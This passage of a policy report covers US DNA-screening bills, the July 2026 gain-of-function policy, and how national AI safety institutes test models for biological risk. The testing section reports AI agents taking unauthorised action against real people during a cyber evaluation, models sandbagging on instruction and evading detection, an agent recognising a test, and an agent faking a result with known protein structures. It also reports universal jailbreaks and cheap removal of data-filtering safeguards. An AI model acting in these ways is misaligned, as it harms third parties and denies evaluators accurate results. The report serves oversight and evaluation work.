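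NTI identifies H.R. 10197 as the bipartisan House counterpart to the Senate bill. It is probably the bill from August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan that ChinaTalk describes as narrower than the Senate's. NTI thinks each bill has strengths and wants the sponsors to combine them. NTI's proposed version would apply to every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer, whoever the customer is. Under it, Commerce would write binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years, and NIST would test the screeners, including against AI-designed sequences.

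A statute could also shift the main penalty from the customer to the supplier. Under NSTM-6, a scientist who buys from a noncompliant company has the most to lose. The company loses its certification and its publicly funded customers, which does not deter a supplier that never had such customers. A statute could let the government fine that supplier directly, so that honest customers would not have to check its compliance themselves.

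Both bills will expire when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the new Congress, where they would start again in committee. NTI already considers this likely and hopes for a law early in the 120th Congress. If a law with NTI's timetable passed in March 2027, binding rules could arrive as late as March 2028, five months after NSTM-6 takes full effect.

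The executive branch could do more in the meantime. Hopkins suggests using federal procurement to require companies that sell to the government to buy screened DNA too. This would reach some private companies that receive no research grants, but not individuals working at home. California has its own screening bill, AB 1864. The letter's signatories say they prefer one national standard to conflicting laws.

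### The July 2026 policy on dangerous research

Screening cannot prevent a dangerous experiment by someone entitled to the material. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, addresses such experiments. It prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home or abroad.

An experiment falls under the ban if it meets two conditions. It must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, and the result must be capable of causing serious harm to society. The outcomes are, in general terms:

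- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it;
- helping it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which species or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that no longer exists.

Earlier American policies relied mainly on lists of pathogens and types of experiment. The new policy applies to any biological agent, which suits a time when AI models can propose unlisted ones. It also explicitly covers plans to make or modify an agent when the idea came from work on a computer.

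The policy separates banned research from "potential" gain-of-function research, which could lead to one of the seven outcomes. Potential gain-of-function research can still be funded after a review. Scientists first state in writing whether their proposal might qualify. If it might, they assess the risks with a committee of at least five experts at their institution. A single national review body then has about 90 days to advise the funding agency on whether the proposed research is banned.

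Most of this depends on scientists classifying their own work honestly and correctly. To check this, the review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work does not qualify. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly turns dangerous must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. The penalties resemble those in NSTM-6, with loss of funding and up to five years of ineligibility. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal analysis, warns that a false statement could also lead to a claim under the False Claims Act.

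Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the policy's vague wording will make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Whether a project is banned or only needs review depends on whether an outcome is judged a "substantial risk" or a "non-trivial likelihood", and two careful committees could easily disagree about which it is. Other experts, quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), argue that stopping carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for natural outbreaks.

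The new test is vague partly because it replaced lists, which were easier to apply. The review body could make the test more predictable by publishing its reasoning on real cases. The policy already requires the body to report every year on its recommendations.

This policy has also been delayed. The previous version was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and universities had already prepared for it when Executive Order 14292 halted it the day before. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) noted that, four days after the order, only the National Institutes of Health had told researchers anything about how the order would apply. The replacement gives agencies 120 days to issue their guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. Until an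 agency has finished its guidance, an earlier suspension of potentially dangerous projects stays in place.

### Research without federal money

According to the policy's first footnote, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would require a new statute, and the government has asked an interagency group to explore one. For now, privately funded research falls into two groups.

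A university that receives federal money for life sciences must look for dangerous projects among all its research, including projects paid for by a company or a foundation, and report them to its main federal funder once a year. This gives the government information it would not otherwise have, but the policy only encourages the university to stop such a project. A company that takes no federal money does not have to report. The government "strongly" encourages it to adopt similar oversight and warns that not doing so may count against it if it later seeks a grant or contract.

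The Federal Select Agent Program's rules are legally binding on both groups. They regulate the possession and use of listed pathogens and toxins, regardless of who funds the research. Because they cover only listed agents, a company could work on a newly designed, unlisted agent without breaking either set of rules.

### Designs on a computer and laboratories run from a distance

The July policy does not ban purely computational work, even using software to design new forms of biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has designated as "of concern". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the policy otherwise only sets up a group under OSTP to monitor developments involving both AI and biology.

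If a team with a federal grant uses a biological AI model to design altered versions of a virus and publishes the sequences, the ban does not apply. The ban does apply if the team then asks for federal money to make the most worrying version. But another group with private funding could make the published sequences without any review under this policy.

There are good reasons for the exemption. A design does no physical harm, most designs fail in the laboratory, and a ban on modelling dangerous viruses would also stop much research on vaccines. But the policy's definition of serious harm includes an "information hazard", meaning harm from knowledge getting out, and a sufficiently accurate design could be one. A review before publication would address this hazard without banning the modelling, and the policy already suggests such reviews to journals for potentially dangerous laboratory research.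 The virologists Alexander Norman and Dalan Bailey have argued in *Nature* that policies on dual-use research should take account of AI, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

Automated laboratories weaken the distinction between design and laboratory work that the exemption depends on. In a "cloud lab", robots carry out experiments that customers specify over the internet, so a customer can get from a design to a physical result without doing any of the work by hand. An AI agent could write the instructions. If beginners' lack of hands-on skill is a real barrier, such laboratories might lower it.

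The July policy does not mention automated or remote laboratories, so they fall under its general terms. A scientist with a federal grant remains responsible for an experiment she sends to a cloud lab, because the rules cover her research wherever she does it. The cloud lab would probably count as a "research institution", since the definition includes any company that conducts life sciences research, but it has binding duties only if it receives federal money. If neither the lab nor its customer does, nobody has to check the experiment. Scientists must also name the "key personnel" on a project, but the policy defines these as individuals, so an AI agent that planned most of the work would not be listed.

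Screening could still catch the DNA needed for such an experiment. But when the laboratory places the order, the supplier may confirm that the laboratory is a reputable company without checking the person giving it instructions. Customer checks would be more useful if the laboratory had to tell the supplier who that person is.

On 26 October 2026 the Treasury published a draft rule that would restrict some American investment in these laboratories abroad. Its list of sensitive technologies includes "laboratory automation or cloud lab infrastructure", according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. The rule would not require a laboratory in the United States to find out who its customers are or what their experiments are for.

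## How national AI safety institutes test for biological risk

Most public evidence about government testing for biological risk comes from the United Kingdom. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests of more than 30 leading models, mainly general-purpose ones. The institute asks the models questions, gives them longer tasks, studies novices who use them and tries to get past the developers' safeguards.

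### Choosing and obtaining a model

In its first year, UK AISI focused on models likely to match or beat the best then available, using training compute as one sign of which models those would be. It acknowledged that this approach could miss other risky systems, as legal compute thresholds also do.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so an institute can test one without the developer's permission. For other models, the institute depends on the developer for access, especially before release. UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that covers high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

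The institute and the developer must also agree on what kind of access testers get. Testing the product as sold, with all its filters, shows what an ordinary user could obtain, while testing a version without safeguards shows what the model could contribute if someone bypassed them or stole the parameters. Testers who see only the filtered product may not be able to tell whether a poor answer means the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards worked.

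Institutes also need a standard for judging which test results indicate danger. UK AISI assesses models partly against the developers' own risk thresholds. This helps a company decide whether to release a model, but any weakness in the company's threshold also weakens the government's test. If the company redefines the threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2, the same test result can lead to a different conclusion.

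### From short questions to whole tasks

The test that requires the fewest resources is a set of questions. In May 2024, UK AISI (2024) sorted its biology questions by the knowledge or experience needed to answer them. A person could answer the basic questions using textbooks and ordinary websites, but would need specific papers or laboratory experience for the advanced ones. Another group, on automating biology, required a detailed understanding of laboratory robots and cloud labs. The institute worded some questions as a novice would.

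Its later sets contain more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry. People with doctorates or similar experience answered them too, which gives a baseline for the models.

A model can answer short questions well and still be little help with a whole experiment. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, therefore describes a method for testing models as scientific assistants on longer work. The model writes a complete protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Other language models grade it on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means something essential is missing. To check the grades, the institute had some of the protocols tried in a laboratory.

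Agent tests go further because the agent gets web search and biology software and has to finish a task without step-by-step guidance. One task is to design a plasmid, a ring of DNA that biologists routinely use in genetic engineering.

The main results up to October 2025 were:

| Test | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended biology questions | Experts, who scored 38% | Models overtook the experts in early 2024, and the best now score up to 60% higher |
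| Troubleshooting a biology experiment, in text | Experts, who scored 44% | A model first overtook the experts in mid-2024, and the best now score almost 90% higher |
| Troubleshooting from images | Experts, who scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Models overtook the experts in mid-2025 |
| Writing a protocol | A ten-point scale, partly checked in a laboratory | Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024 |
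| Designing a plasmid | No human comparison given | Agents could find the parts in online databases but struggled to complete a design |

The percentages in the last column are relative to the experts' scores. A model that scores 60% higher than the biology experts gets about 61% of the marks, since the experts got 38%. In troubleshooting, the best models would score about 83%.

The experts probably scored low because the questions cover many parts of biology and no expert works in all of them. A model trained on text from the whole subject has an advantage on such a test that it would not have over a specialist working on her own experiment.

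The plasmid result also suggests that models could do parts of a job before they could do the whole. Agents retrieved DNA sequences even when the instructions did not name them, but often failed to put the sequences in the right order. UK AISI nevertheless estimates that AI could cut this kind of design work from weeks to days. That estimate is about saving time for someone who can spot the errors, not about whether AI would enable someone who can't spot them to do the work.

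### Studies with people

UK AISI has also run studies with human participants. In one, people without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure, some using leading AI models and others using only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The 4.7 figure is an odds ratio, like the headline figure from Zhang and colleagues, so it does not mean that people were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, this odds ratio would put the AI group at about 54%, or 2.7 times the internet group's rate. If only 5% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group would be at about 20%. The institute's summary gives the ratio but not the two success rates, so readers cannot tell how many novices managed the task.

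The lower end of the interval is well above one, so the benefit for written work looks real. But participants only had to write the instructions, and nobody has shown that they could have followed them.

The institute has published much less about physical work. It reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had access to a language model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It does not give the number of participants, the success rate or any result for a group without AI. Without that comparison, the finding does not measure uplift, since more than half of the internet group in the 2025 laboratory trial grew cells without AI.

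The link between use and success is also hard to interpret, because people who ask the model more questions may simply be more persistent. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, heavy users did no better at growing cells than light users. UK AISI says it aims to release more of its results on how people use models in the laboratory, which would be its most useful addition to the public evidence.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which people with no laboratory experience attempted a complex but common procedure. Some had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the others had only the internet. There were too few participants for a statistically significant finding, but watching them gave the researchers information that a benchmark score would not have. They identified several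 moments when a control on the AI system might limit misuse without getting in the way of legitimate work.

### How long safeguards hold

After measuring what a model can do, the institute tests how easily someone could get the model to do it against the developer's wishes. A jailbreak makes a model answer a request it should refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

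The time needed to find a way past an AI system's safeguards has risen sharply in some cases. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using biological requests that both should have refused. An expert needed about 10 minutes to find a way past the earlier system's safeguards and more than seven hours for the later one. UK AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of protection, such as monitoring conversations as they happen, and expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts did.

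This is good evidence that developers can make safeguards much harder to defeat, but weaker evidence that they generally do. The institute does not name the two systems, and it found that basic, widely known methods still worked on other recent models. Biological misuse is also among the best-defended subjects, so the seven-hour figure is little evidence of how well safeguards resist other kinds of misuse.

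More capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attack and found that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. It concludes that protection depends mostly on how much effort the developer puts into safeguards. Open-weight models do worst because users can remove the safeguards.

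Expert hours may also become a less useful measure of safeguard strength. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can use software to search for jailbreaks, they may need much less time to defeat a safeguard that takes an expert a whole working day.

The institute acknowledges another limit, in that the tests measure whether a model complies with a forbidden request, but not whether its answer is accurate or a novice could understand it. A model that readily gives wrong advice would look more dangerous in these tests than it is.

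UK AISI argues that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used models delay the point at which dangerous help becomes cheap and easy to get, though it does not claim they can prevent all misuse. Governments can use the delay to strengthen other defences. On this view, seven hours is worth having only if governments use the time, for instance to require more DNA suppliers to screen orders.

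### What becomes public

Until the end of 2025, UK AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. A private report lets a developer fix a weakness before attackers learn of it, but outsiders cannot tell whether the developer has fixed it.

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* published some of this in aggregate. In a press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, UK government officials described the report as "putting hard numbers behind a discussion often driven by speculation". But the numbers are difficult to check because the institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and shows trends across models without comparing individual models or developers.

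Institutes have strong reasons to keep their test tasks secret. A published question about a dangerous procedure could help an attacker, and developers might train on it, which would make later scores meaningless. Even more must stay secret when a test compares a model with classified knowledge of weapons programmes, because the government cannot publish even the standard of comparison.

These reasons are less convincing for withholding the names of the models. Learning that a particular model passed or failed would not teach anyone biology. But disclosure might embarrass a company whose cooperation is voluntary, and an institute that needs early access has a reason to avoid that.

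UK AISI has been more open about cybersecurity than about biological risk. In 2026 it published evaluations of the cyber capabilities of three named models, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. These evaluations do not help anyone check Anthropic's judgment that Mythos 5 has not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel biological weapons.

### Two tests of biological AI models

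In October 2026, UK AISI published two studies on biological AI models, which its earlier work had mostly not covered. Both examine safeguards that developers already use. Epoch AI found that developers of biological AI models who use any safeguard rarely filter individual requests. They more often leave sensitive data out of the training set or add safety training later.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied the second of those methods in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Researchers had already shown that further training could give Evo 2 some ability with viruses that its developer had left out of its training data. But there was no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with, so nobody knew how much the filter had achieved. Maiwald and colleagues therefore trained their own models from scratch, using the ESM-2 design in five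 sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data.

They then tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations, among other tasks. Larger models predicted them better. With filtered data, the models kept about 99% of the improvement on non-viral proteins but only about 36% on viral ones (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). The filter was therefore selective, as its supporters hoped, and made more difference in larger models.

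Most of the average loss in accuracy came from a single family of viruses, and accuracy on some others hardly fell. Even if a developer reports that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on viruses in general, the filtering may have had little effect on its accuracy for the virus that matters most.

The protection also did not last. When the researchers trained the filtered models further on the missing data, performance on viral proteins recovered. This took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model, which has 3 billion parameters. The cost rose with model size, so undoing the filtering in a model as large as the biggest ESM3 could cost much more. The $80 figure also doesn't cover the skill needed or the work of obtaining suitable data.

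The other study concerns managed access to models that developers keep on their own servers. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, asked whether an AI agent could rebuild such a model from a published description. The researchers, from UK AISI and SecureBio, gave four agents the training data for three tools, 12 hours on one graphics processor and either the paper's abstract or its full text. The agents had no internet access. The researchers then scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score on one chosen measure:

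| Tool | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A closed-source tool for designing molecules | Whether the designs were chemically valid | All four agents roughly matched the original, averaging 99% to 102% |
| ProteinMPNN, which designs a protein sequence for a given shape | How much of a natural sequence it recovered | Best attempt 112.5%, with the other agents' best between 82% and 98% when they had the full paper |
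| RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures | Whether a sequence could be found that folds into each structure | No clear success |

Each attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average. Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not claim that the agents improved on ProteinMPNN. The agents could focus on the one measure they were judged on, which the original developers had no reason to do.

The result for the closed-source tool is the most worrying for managed access because its developer had withheld both the code and the parameters. Withholding more of the paper would have made little difference. For ProteinMPNN, the agents averaged 92% with the full text and 85% with only the abstract.

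But the agents were given the training data, which an outsider trying to copy a restricted model might not have. The simpler tools also need little computation, unlike the largest biological AI models. Some agents may also have memorized ProteinMPNN's published code during their own training. An automated check found clear or possible signs of recall in 24 of the 72 attempts, mostly for that tool. Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on secret code to protect a model, and they support more work on controlling access to data. The filtering study also suggests that data access matters, because its safeguard worked only as long as the data stayed missing.

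Neither study measured whether the models could help anyone cause harm. The filtering study used prediction tasks, and the tools in the other study are ordinary research software. Both studies tested safeguards but did not determine which biological AI models are dangerous enough to need them.

### CAISI and NIST's guidance

The United States also developed its capacity for this work inside NIST, where Steph Guerra, now at RAND, was responsible for building the federal government's ability to evaluate AI models for national security weaknesses.

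In November and December 2024, UK AISI published accounts of two joint tests with its American counterpart. The two institutes had examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and both tests included biology. Joint testing lets two governments examine the same model in the same short period, and differences between their results can reveal faults in the tests.

The two institutes worked together again in July 2026 to assess the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, and found that it was behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The assessment covered only cybersecurity, although biological risk is at least as pressing for a model that nobody can withdraw.

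NIST's guidance on misuse describes how developers can do similar work themselves. The US institute issued a first draft in July 2024 and a revised one in January 2025. Under the guidance, developers should anticipate how people might misuse a planned model, measure that risk and protect the model's parameters against theft. They should release the model only when its safeguards are adequate, and then monitor for misuse.

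The revised draft has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. It also emphasises marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with existing tools, which is close to what uplift studies try to measure. The guidance is voluntary and lets developers decide how much risk is acceptable, which is also the main weakness of the American state laws.

### Other countries

Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada, France and Australia also have institutes that test AI models. They cooperate with the British and American institutes through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common evaluation standards.

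The joint work UK AISI has announced with these countries mostly concerns evaluation methods or subjects other than biology. A joint exercise in July 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. UK AISI also has separate agreements with the Canadian institute, France's Inria and the Australian AI Safety Institute. The Australian agreement covers evaluation practice and research sharing.

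Tests about dangerous pathogens are hard to share among a large group of governments because every extra copy makes it more likely that the test will leak. Sharing a test of whether an AI agent leaks personal data, by contrast, doesn't make anyone less safe. Smaller countries could still share their general methods for biological testing, or their results without the questions.

*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), from China's Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, reports widespread weaknesses in the biological safeguards of 14 leading Chinese and American models. This is broadly consistent with the results of UK AISI, which has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested.

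### Where the tests fall short

A developer is unlikely to delay the release of a finished model for a laboratory trial like the one in 2025, so an institute testing before release has to rely mainly on quicker tests such as question sets.

Every leading model that UK AISI now tests outperforms its experts at text-based troubleshooting, so comparing models with experts no longer shows how the models differ. The institute plans to test harder skills, such as forming hypotheses and predicting the results of experiments, and to measure how much AI helps different kinds of users. Answers to these harder tests may be difficult to grade reliably, because language models do much of the grading and may miss subtle mistakes in expert-level answers. UK AISI says that checking the graders is still a major concern.

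A model may also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test, which could hide a dangerous ability. UK AISI found that some models could sandbag when told to, sometimes subtly enough to escape detection. It also found that detection became less reliable on a larger model doing a more complex task. As of late 2025, it had no evidence of models sandbagging without being told to.

In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an agent in a closed test environment identified the institute by name despite countermeasures. An agent that can recognise a test has the information it would need to change its answers, though this finding does not show that the agent did so.

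Cheating distorts results in the opposite direction. The institute found it in all of its cyber evaluations, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues found an example in biology. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100% on the RFdiffusion3 task, but its program returned known protein structures instead of generating new ones. The researchers noticed because they compared the output with a public database. If they had looked only at the score, they would have reported that an agent could rebuild one of the most advanced tools in the field.

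Low scores can also be misleading. UK AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate what models can do. A model often performs better with additional software or more computation per task, and a patient attacker could provide both. In mid-2026 the institute showed that raising the usual limits on computation changes how capable an agent appears.

Giving agents more freedom makes a test more realistic but also more hazardous. During one of UK AISI's cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute published an account of the incident and in October 2026 described the security changes it had made. A biological test in which an agent could place real orders with DNA suppliers would need even stricter isolation, which would remove some of the realism the test was meant to add.

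The hardest problem is estimating harm from a test score. UK AISI cautions that its evaluations do not capture everything that determines a model's real-world effect. For example, a high score on troubleshooting does not show whether a person could obtain the materials or would keep going after a failure.

Chan and colleagues propose separate measures for finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. They also want separate results for users with different levels of expertise, and they warn against comparing uplift figures from studies as different as a written test and a laboratory trial. For example, UK AISI's figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds for writing instructions, while the 1.4 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical laboratory task is a ratio of success rates for carrying out physical work. The difference between them is therefore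 little evidence of whether AI has become more dangerous.

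## What authority and resources the institutes have

A national AI safety institute can find that an unreleased model would help someone make a biological weapon and still have no authority over whether the developer releases it. UK AISI and CAISI measure risks and give advice. The EU AI Office also evaluates models, but it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act and can fine a developer that breaks it.

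### Where a worrying result goes

To see the difference, imagine that testers at all three bodies reach this conclusion about the same model two weeks before its launch.

If a test before launch gave a worrying result, UK AISI would tell the developer and national security officials elsewhere in the British government. The developer might add safeguards, postpone the launch or dispute the test. Ministers could urge the company to wait, but no British law on AI lets them order it to. The institute has said since its early days that it is not a regulator and that developers remain responsible for their release decisions.

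CAISI would also tell the developer, and it could tell other federal agencies. In November 2024, under its earlier name, it set up a task force with defence, energy, homeland security and health officials to work on national security risks from AI, including biological ones. None of these agencies has a specific power to stop the launch.

The White House still has a lot of influence over American developers. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report, says that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The government can evidently hold back a model when it wants to. But that restriction was based on users' nationality, and no rule requires the government to restrict a model after a worrying result on a biological test.

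The AI Office staff who receive the result work for the regulator and can use its powers to examine the model or ask the company to hold it back. The developer could challenge the Commission in court but could not treat the finding as mere advice. However, the Commission does not have to intervene, so even in the EU a worrying result leads to a decision by officials, not an automatic ban.

### Legal footing, money and staff

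Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has a basis in statute. Ministers created UK AISI and the Commerce Department created CAISI, so a later government could close or redirect either one without new legislation.

| | UK AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision, 2023 | Decision of the Commerce Department | Commission decision of January 2024; enforces the AI Act |
| Parent body | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission |
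| Money | About £66 million a year | $10 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | A small team with no permanent director as of November 2026 | More than 125 people in 2025, across all its work |
| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Compulsory if the Commission demands it |

The British figure comes from Reporter.gr's Greek news report *ΗΠΑ*, which also reports that the government allotted the institute £240 million in 2025. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years. That is roughly an eighth of what the British institute gets, although most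 of the leading developers are American.

CAISI's $10 million budget is very small for work in biology. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, so the whole budget would pay for about five trials of that size and leave nothing for cybersecurity or other work. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre could use more money, partly because the experts it needs can earn much more in the private sector.

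A small budget also makes the choice of tests more important. The Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* advises CAISI to decide which biological outcomes matter most, and then which capabilities could lead to them, before it writes evaluations. Developers already run many biological tests, and a government would learn little from repeating them on a smaller budget.

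The AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers but had few specialists in biological weapons when it started. In 2025 the Commission offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help with evaluating AI risks, including chemical and biological ones.

### What the new names changed

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

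Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute four months later. Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. In his announcement, Lutnick kept biosecurity on a short list of "demonstrable risks" for the centre to test, alongside cybersecurity and chemical weapons. He also told the centre to guard American companies against burdensome regulation by foreign governments.

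Both countries therefore kept biological testing. The change was larger in the United States, where the body that tests companies' models must now also promote those companies' interests abroad.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in most official documents, as STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) explains. The American centre changed its name again, from CAISI to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though the bills before Congress still use "CAISI". Its job is still to be the industry's main government contact for testing, and its agreements with companies are still voluntary.

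### CAISI and the White House

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST has been filling in.

La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* reprints in full an Associated Press story from 8 November. In it, two former officials say the White House had recently asked staff at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how particular AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why in August. It still publishes guidance, including a recent document, listed by NIST, on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation.

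Critics fear that political staff could alter or withhold findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding about biology. But without published evaluations, outsiders could not tell if someone had, so the critics' worry is hard to dismiss.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, adds another layer above the centre. The president's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), names four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None is from the Commerce Department, the centre's parent.

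Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* says the force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, which puts the deadline in early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The force will also review how companies report incidents and recommend ways to strengthen the government's response "under existing authorities". That wording suggests better coordination but no new power to stop a release. The force is not a laboratory and will not replace CAISI's testers.

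Other White House measures have focused on computer security. In August 2026 the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a test of hacking ability. A month later CBS News reported, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*, that the text was still secret.

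The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September does not give CAISI an obvious role either. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration announced target dates for carrying it out on 3 December. The companies are to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and committees of their boards aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The controls described so far are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Biological misuse is a different problem, because a model can help an attacker while doing what the attacker asked.

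### Bills that would make CAISI permanent

Three proposals in Congress would give the centre a basis in statute:

- H.R. 9363, from Republican Jay Obernolte, would provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026 (the subject of Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million but withdrew an amendment to that effect.
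- The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte wrote with Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* says it would also require large developers to report critical safety incidents to the government.
- The Senate's Future of AI Innovation Act would make it easier to hire technical experts and would require safeguards against threats that AI makes possible, including biological ones, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

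The reports on these proposals describe voluntary standards, evaluations and more money, but no power to demand a model from a developer or delay its release. A statute would still make the centre harder to close, and Congress could use it to require the centre to publish its results. Like the DNA screening bills, these proposals will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027.

South Korea's AI safety institute opened in November 2024 inside a government-funded research body and has had a statutory basis since the AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026. The act lets the science minister operate an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, such as analysing risks and developing evaluation methods.

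The ministry holds the enforcement powers. Developers of very large models must assess and reduce risks and send the ministry the results. If it suspects a violation, the ministry can investigate and order the company to correct it. The institute would therefore be reporting a worrying finding to officials who can give orders, whereas CAISI would not. But the maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), which is very little for a large developer.

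### How developers give access, and how they can stop

CAISI signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes arrangements for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on testing related to national security in May 2026. Neither group of companies includes Meta.

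UK AISI relies on similar goodwill, which can easily fail. In September 2026, the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models before UK access*. A senior official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it.

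UK AISI lacked access to Mythos 5.1, so it could not check the company's conclusion about the model, whose biological assessment outside reviewers had criticised. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that the institute still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

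On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the request, so American developers could again share unreleased models with the British institute (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Sharing remained voluntary, and the reversal gave the institute no right to access the models.

### Should the institutes have stronger powers?

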